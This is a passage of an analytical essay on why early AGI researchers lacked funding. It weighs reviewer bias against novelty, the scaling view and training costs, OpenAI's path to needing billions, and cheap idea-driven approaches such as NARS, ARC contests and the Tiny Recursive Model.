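Funders could also look back on decades of broken promises. Muehlhauser (2016) traced many early forecasts to their original sources for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker:

| Made by | Year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon | 1957 | A computer would be world chess champion within 10 years |
| I. J. Good | 1962 | Machines that design better machines would set off explosive progress in 1978 |
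| Marvin Minsky | 1967 | Within a generation, researchers would have "substantially solved" AI |
| I. J. Good | 1970 | A machine far beyond any human intellect about 1994, give or take 10 years |
| 67 British and American computer scientists | 1972 | Adult human level within 20 years (27%), in 20 to 50 years (32%), or later (42%) |

Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov came 40 years after Simon's talk. But writers have made the record look worse than it was. *Scientific American* repeats a claim that Minsky forecast in 1970 a machine that could read Shakespeare and grease a car. The claim comes from a *Life* magazine article that also got Alan Turing's name wrong, calling him "Ronald", and Minsky denied having made the forecast.

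The field lost a lot of funding when its results disappointed. In 1966 an advisory committee found no sign of useful machine translation of scientific texts, and the US government cancelled all its funding for such projects. A critical report by James Lighthill led Britain to end support for AI in all but two universities, and DARPA cut its own spending around 1973. When enthusiasm returned in the early 1980s, it was mostly for expert systems with narrow commercial uses. AI researchers themselves introduced the term "AI winter" in 1984, while warning one another not to promise too much again. McCarthy had said in 1977 that the field needed "1.7 Einsteins and 0.3 of the Manhattan Project", and the Einsteins first. An official who heard in 2005 that AGI needed only funding had good reason to ask whether anyone had made the conceptual breakthroughs McCarthy thought had to come first.

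However, the people who made those early forecasts were leaders of mainstream AI, and the later AGI community was not unusually optimistic by comparison. Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel (2011), in *How long until human-level AI?*, surveyed researchers at the 2009 AGI conference. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the 21 respondents gave a median date of 2040 for an even chance that AI would pass the Turing test, in which a machine must converse well enough to seem human. A later poll put a similar question about human-level AI to people at two 2012 AGI conferences and to the 100 most-cited AI researchers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives these medians:

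| Group | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI conference attendees | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| 100 most-cited AI researchers | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

Only 29 percent of the most-cited researchers replied, so the match may be partly luck. Still, a funder who distrusted the AGI community because of its typical forecasts should have distrusted the field's leading figures too.

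Cautious forecasters have not done especially well either. The World Economic Forum (2018) published several researchers' guesses about when human-level AI would arrive, including Tomas Mikolov's guess of 50 years. Goertzel joked that it would arrive on December 8, 2026, his 60th birthday. OpenAI's president already says the company has reached AGI, so Goertzel's date may prove more accurate than Mikolov's. AI Impacts reports that the median date for an even chance of human-level AI also moved earlier in larger surveys of machine-learning researchers, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

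When respondents to the 2009 survey were asked to imagine $100 billion in extra funding, they moved their predicted dates for AGI by only a few years. This is hard to reconcile with the argument that the field was starved of money. The sum was 4,000 times the cost of Goertzel's five-year plan, so people who believed that such a plan would lead quickly to AGI should have moved their dates much further. Because of a misprint, some respondents saw $1 billion instead, but even that is 40 times the plan's cost. Respondents may have expected the money to go to the wrong projects, since Baum and colleagues found particular scepticism about massive funding for only a few approaches. Either way, most of the community's members did not seem to think that money was the main obstacle.

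### How reviewers treat new ideas

Vepstas had little faith in academic judgment either. When he wanted to study chaos as a graduate student, people warned him that only cranks did so. Chaos theory became famous shortly afterward. He said academics avoid odd-sounding proposals because a rejected grant can leave them without students, equipment and eventually a job. If reviewers mark down unfamiliar ideas whatever their merit, the AGI community's failure to win grants is weaker evidence against its work.

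*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) tested this in a real grant competition at an American medical school. The school invited short proposals for research on hormone-related disease and received 150. The team randomly assigned 15 proposals to each of 142 accomplished researchers, which produced 2,130 scores from 1 to 10. Reviewers did not know who had written a proposal or who else was reviewing it, so neither reputation nor group pressure could affect the scores.

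To measure novelty, a librarian labelled each proposal with standard medical keywords. The researchers then ranked the proposals by the share of keyword pairs that had never appeared together in PubMed, a large database of published papers. For the 689 scores where they had enough information about the applicants, they compared proposals while allowing for the applicant's publications and citations, the topic, and the length and format of the text.

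The most novel proposal had an expected score 2.67 points lower than the least novel one, a gap of about one standard deviation of all the scores (2.6). Nearly all of the penalty fell on the most novel fifth. Among the more conventional proposals, a little extra novelty helped. Smaller differences in novelty had a smaller effect. In an earlier version of the study, which the Innovation Growth Lab summarises, one standard deviation more novelty lowered a proposal's expected rank by 4.5 percentile points.

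Boudreau and colleagues could not assign novelty at random. They accept that highly novel research may really have worse prospects on average, but they think it more likely that experts misread ideas outside their knowledge. The experiment involved doctors and biologists, so it is only indirect evidence about computer scientists.

Discussion among reviewers may make matters worse. *Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) reports on two grant competitions in which 369 reviewers were shown scores, real or purported, that differed from their own. According to the paper's conclusion, as quoted by Roberto on a management blog, low scores from others influenced reviewers more than comparably high ones. A hostile reviewer can therefore also lower the scores other reviewers give, and an AGI proposal in the early 2000s was quite likely to be assigned a hostile reviewer.

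Novelty was an advantage, however, for finished papers in *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022), which studied about 27,000 manuscripts at 49 journals in the life and physical sciences. The researchers measured novelty by how unusual a paper's rarest combinations of cited journals were. Journals accepted the most novel fifth 5.9 percentage points more often than the least novel fifth, against an average acceptance rate of 32 percent. Conventionality, measured by the typical combination of cited journals, brought a much larger advantage of 19.9 points. A paper can score highly on both if it adds a few surprising links to a familiar body of work.

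One likely reason for the difference is that finished papers, unlike proposals, have results that can persuade sceptics. Half-built architectures such as CogPrime had few such results. The community also published largely in its own journal and conference proceedings, so its papers probably lacked the familiar setting that journals reward.

But this defence works only if the proposals were novel. By Vepstas's account, diagrams of joined modules were common in university AI departments around 2010, and the weakness of hand-built knowledge had been known since the 1980s. A reviewer who rejected such a proposal may have recognised the approach. The novelty penalty is a better defence of stranger designs, such as Wang's NARS, than of the systems Vepstas described.

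### Neural networks before 2012

Reviewers could reject a good approach, as they did with neural networks. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published a 1969 book on the limits of simple networks, funding for the subject fell to almost nothing. In *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023), the machine-learning researcher Andrew Gordon Wilson recalls that it still carried a stigma decades later. Neural network researchers nevertheless eventually won over the whole field.

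Neural network researchers had institutional support. Geoffrey Hinton, their best-known advocate, moved to Canada in 1987 partly because CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, offered a fellowship that supported his research alongside his teaching at the University of Toronto. CIFAR (2024) also describes how Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others persuaded it in 2004 to start a programme on neural computation. A professor with this kind of support can pursue an unpopular idea for decades and train students to continue it.

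Some of the money depended on one determined official, Paul Werbos, who managed a programme at the US National Science Foundation that gave $2 million to Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng. In *When will AI reach human-level intelligence?*, Werbos (2012) recalls that opponents fought the grant bitterly and threatened to sue him. LeCun wanted a network to learn directly from images, which threatened specialists who designed by hand the features that vision programs detect. The team soon broke records in object recognition, then found it fairly easy to apply the same approach to speech sounds and language. DARPA and Google later provided more money. Werbos was praising his own decision, but he wrote this in August 2012, before most of the field agreed with him.

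The turning point came that December, when Hinton and two graduate students presented AlexNet, a network that made far fewer errors than its rivals on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test. *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science* (2025) treats this as the widely accepted start of the deep-learning era. Wilson doubts that researchers would have changed their minds for many years without a benchmark that everyone understood.

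*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a benchmark of this sort has a defined problem, a standard dataset with some examples held back for testing, a scoring method, and a public ranking. Even someone who thought neural networks were nonsense could judge AlexNet by its error rate. The AGI community had no comparable test for showing outsiders that an unfinished system was promising.

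The AGI community's weak standing was not entirely its own fault. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that benchmarks suit deep learning, whose scores rise reliably with scale, and put other methods at a disadvantage. *Position: Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) similarly criticizes benchmarks for pushing alternative goals aside. A system that does many tasks only slightly well would rank near the bottom on each task's benchmark.

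Still, the lack of a test does not seem to be the main reason for the different outcomes. *Jeopardy!* was a public contest that suited systems built from joined modules, and Watson won it. The win partly supports the complaint about resources, because it took a company with 100 programmers to polish a design that Vepstas had attempted alone. But unlike the work of LeCun and Ng, it did not lead to a run of successes in other fields.

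University posts don't explain the difference either, since Wang, Laird and Rosenbloom all had them, and 11 of the 21 people in the 2009 survey worked or studied in academia. The size of the grants explains even less. The $2 million that went to LeCun and Ng would have covered less than five months of Goertzel's plan, and Webmind had already employed 45 people on AGI for about three years. Long-term support probably mattered more than the amount, because it let neural-network researchers keep working until they had results.

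The most important difference was probably that neural networks learn their own features from examples. People do not have to write and check each piece of knowledge, and the same learning procedure can be used for both pictures and speech. Secure posts gave researchers time to develop this advantage, and benchmarks made it visible. The hand-built systems lacked that advantage, so the funders' caution about them looks justified.

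That verdict is harder to extend to every design that funders turned down. Werbos thought few other officials would have backed LeCun and Ng, and he was not an optimist himself, giving less than even odds of a machine with the general intelligence of a mouse by 2100. If most funders would have rejected the approach that went on to transform AI, their rejection of another approach is only weak evidence that it was bad.

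## The view that progress depends on a scale few can afford

Goertzel and the community's critics disagreed about whether its designs were good, but researchers who attribute progress to scaling think the designs hardly mattered. In their view, general methods that learn from data keep improving with more compute and eventually beat anything a few dozen people can design. If they are right, Goertzel's $25 million would have run out before his team reached AGI, whichever architecture he spent it on.

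### "The Bitter Lesson"

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case for general methods in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He starts from the falling price of compute. Most research projects are too short for the fall to make much difference, so researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. On a fixed computer, the obvious way to improve a program is to add what people know about the problem. This helps at first, and researchers find it satisfying. But the improvements level off, and a simpler method that can use the faster computers overtakes the program. Sutton gives four examples:

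| Field | What researchers built in | What overtook it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Human understanding of the game's structure | Deep Blue's massive search, in 1997 |
| Go | Human knowledge, to avoid having to search | Search combined with learning from self-play, about 20 years later |
| Speech recognition | Words, speech sounds and the shape of the vocal tract | Statistical methods, then deep learning |
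| Vision | Edges, simple solid shapes and hand-designed features | Neural networks with very few built-in assumptions |

Sutton recalls that the defeated chess researchers protested that brute-force search was not a general strategy and was not how people played.

The essay also applies to cognitive architectures. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are far too complex for anyone to write down, so researchers should stop building in simple ideas about space, objects or other agents, and build in only methods that can discover such things. A cognitive architecture contains its designers' theory of the parts of a mind, which is the sort of thing Sutton wants to leave out. Hutter's AIXI fits his view better because it is more or less pure search and learning, with unlimited compute.

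The falling prices Sutton describes help everyone, so his argument does not by itself favour the rich. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, assume that the computing power a dollar buys grows by about 38 percent a year, which would give a hobbyist with a fixed budget about 25 times as much compute after ten years. But they also found that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the cost would grow about 6,300-fold over a decade, and the hobbyist would still fall far behind.

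### What scaling laws say

Scaling laws help to explain why laboratories raised their spending so fast. A language model's loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text it has not seen. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the basic law as:

L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss and C is the compute, although C can also stand for model size or the amount of data. L∞ is a floor that the loss cannot fall below, however much compute is used. Researchers estimate A and α from experiments, and a small α means the loss falls slowly as C grows.

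In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues fitted a version without the floor and found an α of about 0.05 for compute. With that value, ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute (2^20). The diminishing returns that Goertzel complained of in 2026 were therefore part of the law from the start.

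Goertzel needed investors' money before he could give them a convincing demonstration. A laboratory with a scaling law can instead train a few small models, plot the curve, and estimate the loss of a model a hundred times larger before anyone pays for it. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), the pattern holds over many orders of magnitude for both language and images, but researchers are still working out why.

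The argument has a gap, because loss is not the same thing as intelligence. Researchers can use the curve to forecast how well a larger model will predict text, but not which abilities it will have or whether they will add up to AGI. An investor in 2019 had to take that part on trust, as Goertzel's investors would have done.

### What the landmark systems cost

Comparing the costs of well-known systems with three budgets helps show when each kind of researcher lost the ability to compete. The first is $20,000, an assumed figure for what a determined private person might spend from savings. The second is $2 million, the size of the National Science Foundation grant to LeCun and Ng, which was generous by university standards. The third is the $5 million a year that Goertzel wanted.

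| System | Year | Estimated cost | What the estimate covers | Compared with $20,000 | Compared with $2 million | Compared with $5 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 2012 | About $1,000 | Two graphics cards | 5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Transformer | 2017 | $930 | Renting compute for one training run | 5% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | $4 million | Hardware use during all of development | 200 times | 2 times | 80% |
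| GPT-4 | 2023 | $90 million | Hardware use during all of development | 4,500 times | 45 times | 18 times |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | $490 million | Training | 24,500 times | 245 times | 98 times |

The AlexNet figure is rough. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network in five to six days on two gaming cards, which sold for around $500 each. Voronoi, a website that publishes charts, takes the Transformer figure from Stanford University's 2024 AI Index. That figure leaves out the experiments before the final run. Google could do those experiments on its own machines.

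The figures for GPT-3 and GPT-4 come from Cottier and colleagues, who count only the share of the hardware's value that each model used up. They estimate that GPT-4's final training run used up $40 million worth of hardware and energy, but that buying the hardware cost $800 million. A newcomer therefore has to rent the machines or find a partner who owns them.

The research group Epoch AI estimated the cost of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, in two ways, from rental prices and from depreciation plus electricity, and got $490 million both times. Both estimates rely on the same guess about how long the chips ran, which is based on xAI's rather vague public statements. Better figures for newer models are hard to get. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose details such as the size or training time of several of their largest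 models.

People relying on their own savings were the first to be priced out. In a July 2017 email, Sutskever estimated that DeepMind had rented 5,000 graphics processors (GPUs) from another part of Google for AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. OpenAI was expecting to pay at most $12 million for 4,400 GPUs, or about $2,700 each. At that price, someone with $20,000 in savings could have bought seven. Cheap breakthroughs were still possible, such as the Transformer in 2017, but some of the most famous results were already too expensive for an individual to produce.

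The university grant lasted a little longer. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates, which put the most expensive training run of a decade ago at less than $1 million. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year up to GPT-4's $40 million, the cost of the largest run passed $2 million in late 2019 and Goertzel's $5 million a year later. But he had at most $0.7 million a year left for computers and an office, and the cost of the largest run would have passed that around mid-2018. These dates are approximate, because real costs jump from one model to the next.

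Cottier and colleagues estimate that hardware made up 47 to 64 percent of development costs for the models they studied, with staff accounting for most of the rest. If that holds for GPT-3, its development cost roughly $6 million to $9 million. As late as 2020, a team with Goertzel's full five-year budget of $25 million could have paid for one of the most important language models in the world, if it had known what to build and had spent the money on little else. By 2023, the same budget would not have covered GPT-4's final training run.

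Cottier and colleagues expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by the start of 2027. Their trend implies a cost of more than $700 million by July 2026, but the estimates Poleg charts have grown only about tenfold since GPT-4, to around $400 million or $500 million. The largest laboratories may have spent more without disclosing it, but a small team could not have paid even the estimated amounts.

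### Compute did not keep anyone out before 2012

In 2012, a result that changed the field came from a system trained on two graphics cards, which an individual could buy. A shortage of compute therefore cannot explain why AGI researchers were outsiders in the 2000s, or why they had no comparable result. The cards would have been a large expense for someone on Arnaudov's income in Plovdiv, but a small one for Webmind or a professor such as Wang.

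For a long time, large companies gained little from owning many more machines. In emails that OpenAI (2024) later published, Sutskever wrote in June 2017 that a large cluster used to let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but not one much bigger experiment. This was a minor advantage, so an academic group could compete with Google. Then engineers learned to make hundreds of GPUs work together on a single experiment, which could be 100 times bigger than one machine could manage in a similar time. Sutskever thought this had raised the size of the smallest competitive cluster by a factor of 10 to 100. He was asking for more GPUs when he wrote this, but AlexNet, which he had helped build as a student, supports his account of the earlier period.

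Someone who credits scaling can reply that computers before 2012 were too slow for everybody. Sutskever wrote the next month that slow computers might have caused all of AI's past failures. The cost of compute makes this reply plausible. If compute per dollar improved by 38 percent a year between 2010 and 2022, GPT-4's final run would have cost about $2 billion at 2010 prices, 80 times the cost of Goertzel's whole plan.

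But this reply does not support the complaint about inequality. If nobody could have bought enough compute, AGI researchers' failure was not due to others having more of it. The reply also weakens Goertzel's claim that his design would have worked on the computers of 2010, unless CogPrime needed far less computing than the systems that eventually succeeded, as he assumed in his budget.

### How OpenAI came to need billions

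OpenAI is a useful test of the scaling view because it started with almost everything the AGI community lacked, including famous researchers, rich donors and a good reputation. It still concluded that it could not afford to reach AGI.

According to OpenAI (2024), Brockman and Sam Altman, now its chief executive, planned to raise $100 million when they started the organisation as a nonprofit in late 2015. Musk, another co-founder, told them to name a much bigger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless", and suggested $1 billion. The nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total was about a seventh of what Musk had suggested, but more than five times the cost of Goertzel's five-year plan.

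In February 2016, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet "because we lack key ideas", and that massive clusters helped but were less important. He changed his mind in 2017, while OpenAI was building a program to play the video game Dota 2. Each experiment used more than 1,000 processor cores just to teach the program a simplified two-player game. The full game, with five players on each side, would need experiments at least ten times larger. Sutskever asked for ten times as many GPUs within two months.

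In his July 2017 email, Sutskever compared AI to physics. Physicists need ideas, but they cannot discover how the universe works with a particle accelerator that is too small. Similarly, "no amount of cleverness" would produce AGI on computers that were too slow. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but he expected researchers to find them if they had enough hardware to run the right experiments in seven to ten days. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million, plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. That was more than three times what Goertzel had wanted in total. Sutskever thought OpenAI would have to increase its hardware spending exponentially, but that AGI would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware.

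Nobody at OpenAI knew how to raise that much from donors. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reproduces Brockman's private notes from November 2017, which record Musk's view that donors who saw the $10 billion figure would "run to the hills". Brockman also wrote that OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, and that more money would not speed it up then. The founders still thought they had to prepare for a future shortage. In January 2018 Brockman reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite" for investments. Musk left the board the next month, and that December he told the others to raise "billions per year immediately or forget it".

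In March 2019, OpenAI announced a new company that would let investors make a profit, with first-round returns capped at 100 times their investment. It said it needed to spend billions on compute, staff and supercomputers (OpenAI, 2019). Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider (OpenAI, 2019). In October, Altman said that OpenAI would probably "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised" (Fortune, 2019). In March 2026, OpenAI announced one funding round of $122 billion (OpenAI, 2026), which is 12 times Sutskever's estimate for all the hardware and nearly 5,000 times the cost of Goertzel's plan.

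OpenAI published most of these emails and notes to defend itself against a lawsuit in which Musk claimed that its leaders had betrayed a promise to keep it a nonprofit. OpenAI therefore had a motive to choose documents that made the need for money look overwhelming. *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the court dismissed the claims in May 2026 because Musk had filed them too late. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* adds that the jurors never weighed the merits.

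The need for compute was probably not the founders' only motive. In September 2017, Brockman and Sutskever admitted to Musk that they had let the prospect of financial returns within two or three years drive their decisions. Still, Musk himself says in a court filing that the founders became concerned in 2017 that AGI would need more money than a nonprofit could raise from donors. Since both sides of the lawsuit agree on this, it is probably true. The emails also predate the lawsuit, and Sutskever changed his mind after an engineering problem that he described in detail at the time.

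OpenAI's forecasts were no more reliable than Goertzel's. In the same July 2017 email, Sutskever predicted that within three years robotics should be completely solved and AI should have proved a long-standing open theorem. He also thought that OpenAI would solve adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a neural network, by the end of that August. None of this happened on time. Investors forgave the missed dates because OpenAI had working systems that improved as it added compute. Its Dota program beat the world's best players at the two-player version of the game a month after the email, and the AGI community had no comparable result.

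### Objections to the scaling view

Sutton's examples all come from fields where more compute improved results. They also all have a clear measure of success, such as games won or words recognised correctly, which a learning program needs. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that compute and general methods keep winning, but asks for what range of problems this holds. He suspects that the lesson could be different outside that range. Sutton's essay cannot settle this, because a history of methods that won does not show how the untested ones would have done. It has no example of a cognitive architecture running on GPT-4's budget. A faster computer would not have corrected the hand-written facts that Vepstas complained of, but not every architecture depended on them.

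The formula for scaling also allows for gains from new ideas. If the floor is small enough to ignore and α is 0.05, a new method that lowers A by 11 percent has the same effect as ten times the compute. A small team might find such a method, just as researchers at Google found the Transformer with a training run that cost less than $1,000. But a rich laboratory can copy a published method and run it with far more compute, so scaling better explains why small teams cannot stay ahead than why they cannot have good ideas.

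Success also attracts money, so the large budgets in the table are partly a reward for earlier work that cost much less. In his January 2018 email to Musk, Brockman listed eight recent advances that were popular with AI researchers. Graduate students had produced three of them, including AlexNet, and all three students later worked at Google or OpenAI. Musk called the Dota victory "the triggering event" for OpenAI's next step, and Sutskever expected funding to grow along with results. OpenAI now describes a "flywheel" in which more compute leads to better models, which bring in the revenue to buy more compute.

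This objection weakens the table as evidence, but not the scaling laws. To measure a scaling law, researchers train similar models with different amounts of compute and compare them, so a laboratory's past success cannot explain the difference. These experiments show that more compute improves such models, but not whether another kind of system would need as much compute.

Followers may also need less money than pioneers. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about 10 percent of it on the final training runs of released models. Most of the rest went to experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. A rival who learns which experiments worked can skip many of the others. MiniMax, a smaller Chinese company, fits this explanation,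 since it put about 23 percent of the $141 million it spent on such compute in a year into final runs. Z.ai, another Chinese company, doesn't fit it as well, because it spent $216 million and put in only 12 percent, close to OpenAI's share. MiniMax spent the least of the three, but its compute spending alone was still 28 times Goertzel's yearly budget.

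## The view that new ideas matter more than computing power

More machines help a laboratory only once somebody has found a method worth running on them. Researchers who put ideas ahead of compute think that finding the method is the decisive step, and that a few people with ordinary computers can do it. They can point to AlexNet and the Transformer, which were both cheap to train. Some go further and think that a system is not very intelligent if it needs vast resources to cope with something new.

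### Intelligence as making do

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Pei Wang proposes defining intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", which makes a shortage of resources part of the definition. Wang says a good definition should stay close to ordinary usage, draw a sharp boundary, lead to fruitful research and be as simple as possible.

The idea goes back to Wang's dissertation, *Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System* (1995), which introduced NARS. In it, Wang required an intelligent system to be finite, open and able to work in real time. A finite system has limited memory and speed. An open one may receive a new fact or question of any kind at any moment. A system working in real time can't postpone its answer until it has checked everything it knows.

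Such a system can never treat a belief as final, so NARS stores two numbers with each one. If w pieces of evidence bear on a statement and w⁺ of them support it, then:

frequency = w⁺ / w

confidence = w / (w + k)

Here k is a constant, usually 1. After four white swans, the belief that swans are white has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.8. If the fifth swan is black, the frequency falls to 0.8, but the confidence rises to 0.83 because the system has seen more swans. Confidence never reaches 1. NARS also gives the most computing time to the tasks with the highest priority, reports the best answer it has so far, and revises that answer if time allows.

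If intelligence is defined as the ability to cope with limited resources, a faster computer lets NARS do more work without making it more intelligent. Hutter's AIXI does not meet this definition because it assumes unlimited compute.

Awkwardly, a system could meet the definition by adapting sensibly and still do badly on every task anyone sets it. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, suggests giving task success slightly more weight, which would be closer to how people judge animals and human experts. Stone (2020), in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, praises Wang's argument but prefers a wider definition.

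A definition also can't establish that a system that uses little computing power will work. Wang has developed NARS for more than 30 years without a public success like AlexNet's. The theory may be missing something, or too few people may have worked on it.

### A design copied from the cortex

Jeff Hawkins, whose theory Arnaudov taught in Plovdiv, bases his argument on how the brain works. He holds that the cortex consists of many similar columns, each of which learns its own models of objects, and that the columns' results are combined by something like a vote to identify what is being perceived. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Hawkins's company Numenta, is turning this theory into open-source software. *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024) describes Monty, the first such system. Each of Monty's learning modules follows a sensor as it moves over an object and records the features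 it finds and their locations. When the sensor later moves over a cup, the module rules out stored objects that don't match until one remains. Learning this way takes far fewer examples than training a large neural network.

In the forum discussion *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, Viviane Clay of the Monty project writes that Monty "doesn't require prohibitive amounts of money/compute". Clay also says that Monty is nowhere near able to replace anyone's job, and that many future uses will need robots, which most people can't get. So Monty needs little money and compute partly because it does little so far, and its present needs are a poor guide to those of a much more capable version.

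*A Thousand Brains on a Thousand Chips* (2026), a Thousand Brains Project talk on scaling up such systems, describes experiments with up to 2,500 learning modules, which represent millions of neurons and billions of connections. Graphics processors work well for mainstream AI but poorly for this design, because it does little arithmetic for each piece of data it fetches from memory. Ordinary processors work better but slow down as the number of modules grows. Chips that compute inside the memory look more promising. A small team can rent graphics processors by the hour almost anywhere, but it may have to wait for somebody else to make specialised chips cheap.

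### Tests that reward cheap learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher, shares Wang's interest in efficiency but also devised a way to measure it. In 2019 he argued that researchers should judge a system by how efficiently it learns new skills, because anyone with enough data can get a high score on a familiar task. He created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC, to test this. A typical puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers helps little. ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of such puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 consists of the games on which OpenAI's Astra did so well.

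ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost per task because the organisation counts efficiency as part of intelligence. ARC Prize also strictly limits compute in its contests. One contest gave entrants $50 of compute for 120 puzzles, about 42 cents each. In 2025 the winning entry solved 24.0 percent of the hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at 20 cents each and earned $25,000. The prize for the best paper was $50,000.

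A year later the winning score was 91.25 percent. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won, that four teams passed 85 percent, and that Tufa Labs won the separate ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56 percent. All the winning programs run offline, and anyone can copy them.

The tight limits apply to answering the puzzles, not to training the model that answers them, so such a rise does not by itself show that ideas matter more than budgets. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard with four modest graphics cards and twelve hours. It was built on an open language model from Alibaba's Qwen series with 176 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns in training. No contestant had to pay for the model's original training. To fit the model on the cards,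 the entry removed parts of it and stored others at lower precision. Frieder credits the score to many complementary choices and says that no single component was decisive, which fits poorly with the hope that one good idea will be enough.

### Seven million parameters

The Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, is a cleaner test because it uses no large model at all. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, trained it from scratch on puzzles alone. Most networks pass a question through many layers once. TRM passes it through the same two layers over and over:

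1. The network starts with the question, a provisional answer and a set of numbers that work as a scratchpad.
2. It updates the scratchpad six times, each time looking at the question, the current answer and the scratchpad itself.
3. It then revises the answer once, using the scratchpad.
4. It goes through steps 2 and 3 three times, which completes one improvement step.
5. During training, a program compares the answer with the correct one after each improvement step and adjusts the network. The next step starts from the latest answer and scratchpad, for up to 16 steps.

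Each improvement step is equivalent to 42 layers (2 layers × 7 updates × 3 rounds), and 16 steps are equivalent to 672. The network reuses the same two layers throughout, so it has only 7 million parameters. Because few ARC puzzles were available, Jolicoeur-Martineau made about 1,000 altered copies of each by rotating, reflecting or shifting the grids or swapping colours. The final answer was the most common one across the copies.

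Making the network bigger reduced its accuracy. After training on 1,000 examples, the two-layer network solved 87.4 percent of very hard Sudoku puzzles, while a four-layer version with about the same total depth solved 79.5 percent. Jolicoeur-Martineau suspects that larger networks memorise such a small set of examples, but says no theory yet supports this.

Training on ARC took about three days on four H100s, Nvidia chips that laboratories use to train large models. That is 288 chip-hours, or about $720 at an assumed rental price of $2.50 an hour. The scores for 2025 below come from Jolicoeur-Martineau and those for 2026 from ARC Prize's *Results*:

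| System | Year | Parameters | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 2025 | 671 billion | 15.8% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | Undisclosed | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| TRM | 2025 | 7 million | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| Grok 4 | 2025 | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 2026 | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 2026 | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 94.2% |
| GPT-6.2 | 2026 | Undisclosed | 98.5% | 95.8% |

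TRM's scores are for ARC's public puzzles, so small differences between rows mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. In 2025 a network that cost hundreds of dollars to train beat several of the best-known language models. Grok 4 did better, but its training cost almost 700,000 times as much. By November 2026 the leading general models scored far higher than TRM on both tests, and they could also write software and prove theorems.

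TRM is still a long way from a general system. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained separate networks for Sudoku, mazes and ARC, and the design that did best on Sudoku solved none of the mazes. On ARC, the network learns a separate code for each puzzle, so it needs more training before it can attempt a new one. TRM can also give only one answer to each question, which rules out conversation and most writing. The idea has still been fruitful in its own area, and *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) cites about ten other papers on small recursive networks.

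Its inventor, Jolicoeur-Martineau, worked at Samsung's AI laboratory in Montreal, and two Canadian research bodies helped with computing. The $720 excludes the cost of failed attempts, several of which the paper lists. An independent researcher could have paid for the final run, but might not have had the salary or the freedom to try things that didn't work.

Mithil Vakde, a physics graduate in Bangalore, then did much the same for less than a dollar. *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes how Vakde trained a small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. The model matched TRM on ARC-AGI-1 and scored 7 percent on ARC-AGI-2. Vakde wants to keep experiments cheap enough that anyone in the world can take part. At this cost, someone in Arnaudov's position could use savings to test dozens of ideas.

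### What earlier discoveries cost

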